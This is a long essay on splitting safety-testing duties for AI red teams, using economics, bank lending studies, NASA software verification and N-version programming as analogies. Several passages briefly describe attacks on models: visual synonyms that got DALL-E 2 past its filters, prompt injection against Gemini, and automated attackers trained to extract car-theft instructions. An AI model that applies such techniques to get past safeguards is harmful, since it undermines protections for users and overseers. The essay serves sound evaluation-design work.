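Splitting duties changes who can hide an error, but people also need a reason to do their part well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of the work.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The employer has an imperfect measure of one task and no measure of the other. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The worker will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between the tasks.

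A worker with two tasks will attend to both only if a little more effort earns the same in each. If only one task is measured, extra effort on the other earns nothing, so any bonus for the measured task will draw all the worker's attention to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker is happy to take financial risks. This depends on the tasks competing for attention, because if work on one makes the other easier, a bonus can help both.

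Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of teachers who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A red team that trains a model on its golden set spoils its test in much the same way.

Successful attacks are easy to count, but a bonus for each one encourages red teamers to stay with what works, because a week spent on an unfamiliar style of attack may produce no successes. Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have stayed with what worked.

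Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. In their model, one person should be responsible for each task, and the tasks that are easiest to measure should go into one job and the rest into the other. The employer can then pay for results in the first job without distorting the second. This result depends on extra assumptions, and the real-world evidence they cite is correlational. For example, electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent ones where individual sales are hard to measure.

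For a red team, this would mean one job refining known attacks and another that combines searching for new styles of attack with careful rating. An accountant would object to the second job because the person who finds a new attack would also judge whether it worked. The accountant wants to prevent concealment, while Holmstrom and Milgrom want to keep a bonus from distorting effort, so they may divide the work differently. A fixed salary combined with dynamic separation, under which people can rate others' attacks but not their own, would satisfy both.

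*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can help to give two people opposite goals. Imagine a board that can approve a chatbot, reject it or order more tests. It orders more tests when it has no evidence, or when the evidence is equally strong on both sides. The board can't see how hard anyone searched for evidence, so it can base rewards only on the final decision.

If the board hires one neutral investigator, it can't reward her for a decision to order more tests, because she could bring that about by doing nothing. It has to reward her for an approval or a rejection. But once she has found a serious failure, she has no reason to look for evidence that it is harmless in practice. If she found some, the board would order more tests instead of rejecting the chatbot, and she would lose her reward. If the board instead hires two investigators, and one gains from approval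 and the other from rejection, each has a reason to search for evidence on one side.

The argument is weaker if the board can reward the evidence itself. It can often do this for successful attacks, because anyone can rerun them and check the result. Evidence of safety is harder to reward, since a list of failed attacks may mean either that the model is strong or that the search wasn't thorough. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side.

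Differences in belief can also produce this effect, without opposite rewards. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modelled advisers who want the same thing as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. The more an adviser disagrees, the harder she works to find evidence, but the less of it she reveals. The decision maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. A red team could apply this by recruiting someone who doubts that the model is safe and requiring her to hand over her failed attacks along with the successful ones.

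All of these arrangements can break down if the people in them collude. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) models an employer, a worker and a supervisor who may find evidence about the worker and can hide it but not forge it. If Daniel, the worker, would lose £4,800 when Priya, his supervisor, reports him, he can offer her anything up to that amount to keep quiet. The firm therefore has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to her as his best offer. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) adds the case where the supervisor is paid to stop looking, which leaves no false report to discover later.

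Red teamers can collude without a bribe, since two colleagues who rate each other's attacks may learn that generous ratings are returned. Blind rating makes this harder, but it does less to limit pressure from a manager who wants the model released and decides whose contract to renew. Outside auditors face a similar problem when the developer pays them.

### Loan officers who rated their own loans

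The clearest field evidence on role overlap comes from lending. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied records on 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from the small and medium business division of a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5. Bad news about a firm could therefore reflect badly on the officer who had recommended the loan.

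The bank's policy was that an officer should keep a firm for at most three years, so officers could tell when a successor was likely to take over and perhaps find what they had left out. The researchers compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms.

During the first two years, the officers became more optimistic than the other banks, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. After controlling for the other banks' ratings, the researchers found that firms rated 2 at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1.

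This is good evidence that the prospect of rotation caused the change, because the three-year limit depended on when the officer took on the firm, not on the firm's performance. The ratings also improved when no handover took place that year. A separate computer rating, which the officers could not adjust, showed no such pattern.

The researchers also followed the officers' careers. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms. When the successor reported the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news within six months of taking over saw no such damage. These results fit the explanation that officers feared exposure, but they are less clearly causal, since officers with many bad loans may also have been worse at their jobs.

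The 2010 study by Hertzberg and colleagues measures the effect of one rule at one bank, so it doesn't show whether rotation every year would be better or worse. A new officer has to learn what the old one knew about a firm, and an officer who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn much about it.

Rotation can also weaken responsibility. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotation works well when a bank can verify what each officer did. When decisions depend on impressions that nobody else can check, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, and both may put in less effort. For a red team, this is a reason to keep full transcripts, which a successor can check, instead of relying on notes that a model "seemed robust".

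### A second person who can refuse

Rotation puts a new person in the job later, whereas the bank studied in Berg (2015), *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, had two people involved from the start. Its loan officers earned more if they lent more. Its risk managers had fixed salaries and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. A loan officer could approve a low-risk mortgage alone, but riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval.

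In May 2009 the bank extended this requirement to more kinds of mortgage. In the 2014 draft of the paper, which covers 76,372 applications, Berg found that the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% for the newly affected mortgages after the change, relative to unaffected mortgages.

Berg also compared mortgages just on either side of the new threshold. Among loans for 90% to 100% of a home's value, those with a credit rating of 5 needed only the loan officer's approval, and 4.36% of them defaulted. Those with a rating of 6, which is worse, also needed a risk manager's approval, and 2.54% defaulted. After adjusting for how defaults generally vary with ratings, Berg estimated that the risk managers had cut the odds of default by about two thirds.

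Both comparisons support a causal conclusion. The default rates of affected and unaffected mortgages had followed similar trends before May 2009, and the bank's staff told Berg that the threshold had no other use. Loan officers sometimes changed application details to avoid a review, but Berg could see their original entries. When he corrected for these changes, the estimated reduction in defaults shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

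It is less certain why the risk managers made such a difference. They may have been better at judging loans. Berg tested this by comparing experienced with inexperienced loan officers, and found that a risk manager's involvement helped both groups about equally. In slides on the study, he describes a devil's advocate as someone who does not know more but has different incentives. His test doesn't settle whether the risk managers were better judges, because it compares loan officers with each other and not with risk managers. The bank also didn't try having a second loan officer review the same applications, so some of the benefit may come from having a second reviewer, whatever that person's incentives.

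The bank also made fewer loans when a risk manager was required. Of the applications that needed one, 28% led to a loan, compared with 43% of the others, although some of that gap may reflect differences between the applicants. Berg's rough formula implies that about 10% of the rejected loans would have defaulted within two years, or 5% a year. (The draft gives 15%, which does not follow from the formula.) If the bank recovered 69% of the money after a default, as it expected on average for this group, it would have lost about 1.6% a year to defaults on these loans and earned a margin of about 1%, so rejecting them probably saved a little money.

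A bank can't simply replace the risk manager with a formula if the loan officer supplies the numbers. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank that approved loans on hard data alone and paid its officers by volume. The officers increasingly entered the same application several times to get it over the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A safety team could do something similar by rewording a model judge's instructions until the measured attack success rate falls below the limit for release. A log of every attempt, kept by someone else, would expose this.

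These studies measured misleading ratings and bad loans, not fraud. *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk* covers more banks and reports that US bank holding companies with stronger internal risk controls had healthier loan portfolios and fewer risky trading assets. It is weaker evidence for separating duties because it treats risk controls as a package. It also doesn't measure fraud, which is hard to study this way because weak controls make it both easier to commit and harder to discover. A firm where one person handles every duty may have a clean record only because that person's fraud was never discovered.

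### When there are too few people

A firm with two office workers can't give each of the four duties to a different person, but it can use compensating controls instead. The owner can receive the bank statements directly, someone else can do the clerk's work while the clerk takes a compulsory holiday, or an outside bookkeeper can check a random sample of payments.

Checking even a small sample can be effective against repeated fraud. Suppose Daniel hides 4 fake payments among 200 each month, and the owner checks 20 at random against evidence from outside the office. The owner has about a 35% chance of picking at least one fake in the first month and a 92% chance over six months. Deterrence may matter more than detection, since the Argentine loan officers improved their ratings before anyone had taken over their files. But the owner would probably miss a single large theft, so it makes sense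 to check every payment above a certain size as well.

The same approach makes it cheaper to check a red team's ratings. Having a second rater check a random tenth of 10,000 answers would cost about $6,400, instead of the $64,000 calculated earlier for all of them. If the attackers had misjudged 500 of the 10,000 answers in their own favour, the sample would include about 50 of these, enough to reveal the problem. The second rater must see the original answers without knowing the first ratings. The team should also have every high-severity case rated twice, for the same reason that the owner checks every large payment.

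### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Daniel knows about his fraud, and the loan officers knew more about their borrowers than they reported. The controls worked, or could have worked, by making such knowledge harder or less rewarding to hide. A red team that has never thought of spreading an attack over ten messages isn't hiding anything, and it will write the same incomplete test whether or not a colleague rates the answers.

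In the example from the previous section, the golden set gave a failure rate of 3.1% when the true rate was 10.8%. Suppose a biased rater also ignores one failure in five, which lowers the measured rate to 2.5%. Replacing him with an honest rater returns it to 3.1%. This corrects 0.6 points of the 8.3-point error, and the rest remains because the attacks are the same.

If training had worked equally well on every style, the true failure rate would be 2%, the biased rater would report 1.6%, and replacing that rater with an honest one would remove the whole error. The benefit of separation therefore depends on whether most of the error comes from the team's ratings or from its choice of attacks.

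Sampling has the same limitation. A reviewer who draws 1,000 items from a golden set can find wrong labels but not attacks that nobody wrote. Auditors face a similar problem when a company leaves debts out of its books, so they look outside the ledger, for example by asking suppliers what the company owes them. A red team can likewise look at user complaints, public attack datasets and other teams' findings, but nobody has a complete list of the attacks that might work.

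Banks also eventually learn whether a borrower repays, so they can judge their loan officers. A safety rating often has no later outcome to compare it with. If Mara calls an answer dangerous and a second rater calls it harmless, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which. More raters will help only if the criteria are clear and the raters know the subject well enough to apply them.

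The comparison with accounting is most useful for the split between attacking and rating. Both attackers and developers may have a reason to judge doubtful cases in their own favor, and a separate blind rater can limit this. The rule about holding assets also applies quite directly to a held-out set. If the people who train the model can't open the set, they can't train on it by accident or on purpose. But access rules can't stop them from writing near-copies of its items, which they may still do if they share the test writers' ideas.

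Concealment and ignorance also call for different reviewers. In Hertzberg and colleagues' model, a loan officer becomes more honest because her successor may find the same bad news. The threat is greatest when the successor knows where to look. A developer should therefore choose someone with expertise similar to Mara's to check whether she has graded her own attacks too generously, because that person can tell whether a phishing email would work. The developer also needs someone who learned to attack models in a different way to find attacks that Mara has never considered.

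## What independent verification of safety-critical software has shown

Engineers who check flight software look for mistakes that the programmers made in good faith and cannot see. They rarely suspect fraud, so their experience is a better guide to a red team's blind spots than an accountant's experience is.

Testers verify a program by checking that it matches its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Suppose the specification for a Moon lander requires the engine to stop when a sensor in the legs registers a jolt. A tester can verify that it does. But if the legs also jolt when they unfold a kilometre above the surface, a program that matches the specification will stop the engine too early and crash the lander. Similarly, a developer can verify that its chatbot refuses to write phishing emails without knowing whether it would help a criminal write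 a script for a scam phone call.

### Three kinds of independence

Standard 1012 of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines the independence required for independent verification and validation (IV&V). An earlier edition, IEEE (2005), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and NASA's current rules use the same three categories. IEEE (2025) is a newer edition. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written for a review of the Space Shuttle's software, explains the three categories in more detail.

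Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the software and work out for themselves what it should do. They should also have their own test tools. If they have to share the developers' tools, they should test those tools first, because a faulty tool can hide the same error from both teams. A red team and its checkers run this risk when they share a model judge.

Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a separate organisation and choose what to test and how. They send their findings to the developers and to management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget and so can't end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere. An office can have one without the other. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director,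 outside the Shuttle programme, but the programme supplied part of its funds.

IEEE describes five common arrangements:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the company managing the whole project | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
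| Internal | The developer's own employees, preferably not those who built the software | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded | The developer's own employees, who work alongside the builders and check that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

These grades are open to argument. IEEE credits the modified form with full financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget, but the National Academies point out that the checkers' money still comes from the same part of the managing company as the developers'.

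Separating checkers from developers usually slows feedback. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that findings take longer to reach developers when the checkers are further from the daily work. Embedded checkers give the fastest feedback, but they sit in the same meetings as the developers and may approve a bad group decision without realising it. The US Navy chose full separation for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory developing the software and another checking it.

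The right choice depends on how much harm a failure could do. According to IEEE, regulations generally require the classical form where an error could kill people, lose a mission or cause serious social or financial loss. The modified form suits software one level less critical. Standards in other industries also require more independence as the potential harm increases. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires someone other than the author to make more of the checks when a failure would be more dangerous. The requirements in IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, range from a separate person for the least critical systems to a separate organisation for the most critical.

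### IV&V at NASA

A failed seal, not faulty software, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the accident led to a wider examination of how NASA oversaw safety. NASA traces its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme, founded in 1993, to the presidential commission on the accident and to the National Research Council. SpaceNews reports that Congress provided $12.4 million in 1991 and that the programme's centre in Fairmont, West Virginia, opened in June 1994.

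NASA's current rule, *SWE-141*, requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion, and projects carrying significant radioactive material. It also covers some cheaper projects with important payloads, and senior managers can add others. The checkers cannot work for a company associated with the developer. A project that wants less IV&V has to ask NASA's chief of safety, who does not answer to the project.

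Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard*, independent verifiers concentrate on the parts of the software where a hidden defect is most likely and would do most harm, rather than repeating all of the developer's work. They must run their own tests on every software requirement connected with a hazard. For other requirements, they can review the developer's test plans and results. The project has some influence over what they examine because they negotiate their plan with it, although a NASA safety authority must also agree to the plan.

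An AI developer could divide effort this way fairly cheaply. For example, outside checkers could write and rate their own attacks that seek help with biological weapons, but only review the red team's records on rude language.

### Does IV&V find more faults?

The evidence is thinner than the number of rules might suggest. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes a NASA-funded experiment on a US Army method of IV&V. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had an IV&V team. In each phase, the researchers recorded the faults each group found and how long it took to remove them.

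*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), an earlier report on the experiment, reports that the group with IV&V found errors earlier and took significantly less time, on average, to remove them. Its finished system was also substantially more robust in a test of whether it operated correctly.

The experiment compared only two groups, no matter how many faults they found. A statistical test on the faults can show that the groups differed, but not that IV&V caused the difference, because one group may have had better programmers. The IV&V team also brought extra people, so testing whether its independence mattered would have required a third group with the same number of extra people working as ordinary developers. Berg's study of bank loans had a similar gap.

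NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got the opposite result. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* compared two medium-sized flight dynamics projects that used IV&V with two similar past projects that did not. IV&V did not improve the process or the product on measures such as productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. This comparison is also small, and the older projects may have differed in ways the laboratory did not measure. Together, the two studies leave open whether IV&V helps on ordinary projects.

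People who use IV&V on critical systems tend to think well of it. The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that its checkers had found errors everyone else would have missed. It also believed that developers took more care when they knew a capable team would check their work. The loan officers in Argentina rated firms more honestly when a successor was due, which gives some independent support to the second claim.

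### What the return-on-investment figures measure

NASA has also tried to show that IV&V pays for itself. The usual argument is that a fault costs more to fix the later somebody finds it. NASA's *ROI Example* supposes that a program has 100 faults, each of which costs $1,000 to fix during testing and $10,000 once the software is in use. The developers find 75, and independent testers find 15 of the remaining 25. The independent testers save 15 × $9,000, or $135,000, before subtracting the cost of their own work.

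If the developers would have found ten of those 15 faults themselves a month later, still before release, the saving falls to $45,000. Independent testing that cost $60,000 would then lose money, although it would have saved more than it cost under the first assumption.

Hunt (2012), a consultant, notes in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* that most studies make the first assumption. He cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns from 1.5 to 12 times the investment but no common method for calculating them. In his own calculation, full IV&V costs 30% as much as development, and a fault is assumed to cost 100 times as much to fix after delivery. On these figures, IV&V breaks even if, for every 1,000 lines of code, it catches 3 faults that would otherwise have reached users. Hunt expects it to catch 7 to 10, so it looks like a good investment.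 But if a late fix costs only 10 times as much, IV&V has to catch 30 faults per 1,000 lines to break even, and it loses money at the rate Hunt expects.

NASA's most impressive figure for its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme was a return of 83 to 1, worth $1.6 billion in 2006 alone. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs how the programme arrived at it. The programme counted 2,239 serious issues that its checkers had raised and weighted each by how much more a fix would supposedly have cost once the software was in use. The weights went up to 200 for issues raised at the requirements stage. They added up to 186,505, an average of 83 per issue. The programme then multiplied its $19 million budget by 83 to get the $1.6 billion.

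The 83 is therefore only the average of the assumed weights, and it doesn't include the cost of finding or fixing the issues. The essay estimates that the same method would give a "return" of less than 3 if the developers would otherwise have caught each issue one stage later.

The people who produced these figures had a stake in them. NASA's IV&V programme was reporting on its own value to the agency that funds it. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined a Shuttle update, and one of the researchers worked for Intermetrics, which NASA had paid to do IV&V on the Shuttle. IV&V exists to prevent this kind of overlap, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

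### Why a second pair of eyes may miss the same fault

One argument for outside checkers is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A programmer who assumes that a jolt means the lander has touched down will probably test the program with jolts on the ground, and feel surer of the assumption when the test passes. NASA's handbook warns of such unintentional bias, and Hunt writes that developers want to show that the software works, while IV&V staff try to break it.

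Having an outsider try to break the software helps only if the outsider can think of the case that the programmer missed. A tester determined to make the lander fail, but who assumes, like the programmer, that its legs jolt only on landing, will write more tests of the same kind.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how often people working separately make coinciding errors. They tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million uses. Engineers had already relied on pairs of such programs in the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways.

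Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and had corrected the specification after difficulties in an earlier experiment so that ambiguous wording would not cause shared mistakes.

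Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Each test required 241 results, and a program was counted as failing if any of them differed from the output of a 28th, heavily tested program. They called this the gold program, and they used its output as the reference, as evaluators use the labels in a golden set.

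Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. But when programs failed, they often failed together. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, which chance can't plausibly explain. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

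Programs written as far apart as Virginia and California still failed on the same tests. In a million tests, one Virginia program failed 323 times. One of the California programs failed on all 323 of those tests, though it failed only 936 times in total. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 17. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three programs by different authors failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

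### How people who never met made the same mistakes

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in knowledge. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they can do by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

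Other failures coincided even though the mistakes were different. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson explained that the same difficult input could trigger faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits this explanation.

Even the student with the most experience in this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

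The specification was probably not to blame, but if it had been, the experiment could not have revealed much. If a specification leaves out a danger, programs that follow it faithfully will all leave out that danger, and they will agree with each other. A red team and its checkers have the same problem when they work from the same list of harms.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students following a casual process, that the problem was too small to allow real variety, and that the testing was inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote a program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

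In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or tested whether failures were independent. After they accepted their programs, further testing found five more faults, two of them identical. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misunderstandings.

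The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Students at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. The researchers, who included one of the critics, ran 921,000 tests. Knight and Leveson report that the failures were again not independent. A vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, a large improvement but much smaller than independence would give.

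Some of the objections still stand. Both experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not hold for other problems. Professionals might make fewer shared mistakes, or more if they had all learned the same habits, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to red teams. But the experiments do show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent, contrary to what the earlier calculation with a second team assumed.

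Knight and Leveson proposed studying what people tend to get wrong and designing around it, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance for variety. For red teaming, that means choosing a second team for what its members know, for example by including a fraud investigator or a speaker of another language.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If the models learned from much the same text, their versions may share even more mistakes than the students' did. For the same reason, a safety team that asks three similar models to write attacks may be wrong to count them as three independent attackers.

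### Where AI differs from flight software

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that progress in assessing AI risks will depend partly on independent evaluation. It also explains why methods from older industries transfer poorly to AI. People use general-purpose AI for almost anything, so its developers can't list the ways it might fail, which engineers in aerospace and nuclear power can usually do for their systems.

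Without such a list, there is no complete specification to verify. Knight and Leveson could use their gold program to check all 241 results on every test, but there is no comparable reference for deciding whether a phishing email is too clumsy to count as harmful. Much of the work in AI is therefore validation. NASA's checkers start by asking whether the requirements are correct and complete, and an AI developer could likewise have outsiders criticise its definitions of harm before anyone writes an attack.

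Attackers also adapt, whereas Knight and Leveson tested their programs on radar echoes generated at random to match what engineers at Boeing thought realistic. One program failed only twice in a million tests, which is an excellent result if nobody is deliberately searching for the inputs that make it fail. But a person who finds one weakness in a chatbot can use it every day and post it online for others. The failure rate on a fixed set of tests is a poor guide to how long a determined attacker would need to find a weakness.

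The third difference is that repairs to a chatbot generalize less reliably. A programmer who adds the missing 180-degree case fixes the program for every set of points arranged that way. Training a chatbot on a prompt that defeated it may not fix its responses to similar prompts, as Anthropic found with its near-copies of the honeypots.

This creates a problem for the quick feedback that the National Academies consider the greatest value of IV&V. The Shuttle's checkers could hand over every failure they found and rerun the same test after the repair. If a chatbot's checkers hand over every successful attack prompt, the developer can train on those prompts, and the checkers will need new ones to find out whether the repair worked.

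None of these differences weakens the case for managerial and financial independence. Checkers who can choose what to test, publish unfavorable findings and keep their budget are useful whether they examine an autopilot or a chatbot. Technical independence is harder to arrange for AI because it depends on what the checkers know as well as who employs them.

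## Deciding which duties to separate

Few developers can give every job in safety testing to a different person, so they have to decide which combinations would distort a score most. That decision starts with a list of duties:

1. Choosing threats, meaning the harms and the kinds of attacker to test for.
2. Inventing attacks.
3. Writing rating rules, the criteria for what counts as a failure.
4. Rating.
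5. Writing the golden set.
6. Producing training data.
7. Training the model.
8. Deciding on release.

An AI model can hold these duties too.

### The case for one team

The person who invents an attack usually understands it best. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI asks its testers to record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, its severity and how they judged the severity. They expect these records to need more detail as conversations get longer and models start to operate other software. A tester might record that a story about a novelist produced a phishing email, but leave out the eleven failed versions that taught her the chapter number in the prompt mattered more than the novelist. A colleague who works only from her record could write a thousand training examples about novelists and miss the main reason the attack worked.

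Handovers also take time. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 got past its defences against sexually explicit images with visual synonyms, which are descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Delay does more harm after a release. If 40 people a day use a jailbreak, five extra days of handovers allow 200 more uses.

Sometimes one discovery leads to both a fix and a test. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI used the testers' data to build both a defence against this and a test that detects departures from the preset voice.

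An attacker may also need to know the defences. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports on defences against prompt injection, including spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Spotlighting worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against attacks that adapted to it. A red team that knew nothing about the defence could have reported a score that made it look more effective than it was.

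Google DeepMind automated its attacks on Gemini because searching for weaknesses by hand was slow, and it also used those attacks in training. The automated attacker generated prompt injections designed to extract sensitive information, and the company trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate without much effect on Gemini's performance on ordinary tasks.

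In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), AI models take on even more of the duties by choosing the threats, inventing the attacks and rating the results. GPT-4T suggests goals for an attacker, such as getting instructions for stealing a car. OpenAI then trains a separate model to trick ChatGPT into giving those instructions, and rewards it when automatic judges rate the attack as successful. OpenAI can use the same attacks for training and for testing.

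The attacking model gets an extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. OpenAI added this because automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. The reward compares each attack only with the model's own past attempts, so it can't reveal a style of attack that the model never comes across.

### Tests that improve a model and tests that judge it

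These are good reasons to let one team find and repair weaknesses, but they give less support for letting that team also produce the score used to decide whether the model is ready.

A team testing a model to improve it looks for failures and can train on every prompt that causes one. A test meant to judge the model should show how it handles attacks that played no part in its training, so the developer should label every test item with its purpose before anyone uses it. An item reserved for judging can become training material later, but neither it nor its close variants can then be used for judging again.

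The drawback of this is that the judges can't hand over everything they find. They can tell the builders that the model writes phishing emails when an attacker spreads the request over several messages, but keep the prompts to themselves, so the builders have to work out the details again. Even that hint lets the builders write thousands of training examples in the same style, which should make the model safer but also makes the style familiar to it. If a failure is dangerous enough, the judges should hand over the exact prompts at once and write new ones for the test.

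### Marking the pairs

The table covers all 28 pairs of the eight duties for a test used to judge a model. "Safe" means one person can hold both duties, "control" means one person can hold both with the named safeguard in place, and "apart" means different people should hold them.

| Duties in the same hands | Mark | Reason | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats, with writing rating rules, rating or writing the golden set | Safe | All four depend on knowing what would do harm | The test lacks any harm missing from the list, but splitting the jobs would not add it |
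| Inventing attacks, with producing training data or training | Safe | The attacker knows why the attack worked | Training covers only the attacker's own styles |
| Producing training data, with training | Safe | Repairs are quicker | The model starts to refuse harmless requests, and nobody notices until the next test |
| Writing rating rules, with rating | Safe | The author knows what each rule means | Other raters can't apply the rules consistently |
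| Choosing threats, with inventing attacks | Control: ask outsiders to add threats | Attackers know what is feasible | The list contains only threats they already know how to attack |
| Choosing threats, with producing training data, training or deciding on release | Control: fix the list before testing and record removals | A shorter list makes the model look better | An awkward threat disappears |
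| Inventing attacks, with writing rating rules | Control: re-rate old answers after every change | New attacks expose gaps in the rules | The rules change so that a favourite attack counts |
| Inventing attacks, with rating | Control: nobody rates their own attacks | Attackers want their attacks to have worked | Doubtful answers count as successful attacks |
| Inventing attacks, with writing the golden set | Control: keep these attacks out of training and add prompts from elsewhere | Good attackers write hard test items | The test contains only familiar styles |
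| Inventing attacks, with deciding on release | Control: set thresholds in advance | The attacker can explain how serious a failure is | One vivid attack outweighs all the other evidence |
| Writing the golden set, with writing rating rules or rating | Control: a second person labels a sample | The jobs need the same expertise | One person's mistake becomes the reference answer |
| Writing rating rules, with producing training data, training or deciding on release | Control: fix the rules before testing | Softer rules give a better score | A warning followed by a phishing email starts to count as a refusal |
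| Rating, with producing training data | Control: blind rating, with a second rater for a sample | Both jobs require knowing what a good answer looks like | The rater prefers answers that resemble the training examples |
| Writing the golden set, with deciding on release | Control: fix the set before testing and record deletions | The decision maker knows what evidence the decision needs | Items that the model fails disappear |
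| Writing the golden set, with producing training data or training | Apart | The same ideas enter the test and the training, even if nobody copies an item | The score improves more than the model does |
| Rating, with training or deciding on release | Apart | A good rating makes the rater's other work look successful | Doubtful answers count as refusals |
| Deciding on release, with producing training data or training | Apart | People want to see their own repairs released | A known failure goes out as acceptable |

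These marks are judgements. The best evidence concerns the loan officers who rated their own loans and the Claude model that Anthropic trained on near-copies of its test. Most of the other rows are based on argument or analogy.

When the rating rules are fixed in advance, red teamers sometimes find a harm that no rule covers. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's teams then have to decide whether to write a new policy. A team should be free to add a rule during testing, as long as it also applies the new rule to earlier answers and reports the score under both the old and new rules.

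A team has to check every pair of duties that a person holds, because two acceptable pairs can create an unacceptable third. Suppose Mara invents attacks and turns them into training data, which is an acceptable pair. She then starts writing golden items, which is acceptable for an attacker if a control is in place. But she now writes both the test and the training data, and those duties should be separate according to the table. The same overlap is harder to notice when two people who have never met hold these duties but get their prompts from the same AI model. The team can address both cases by asking where the idea for each golden item came from, and whether the same person or model also supplied training data.

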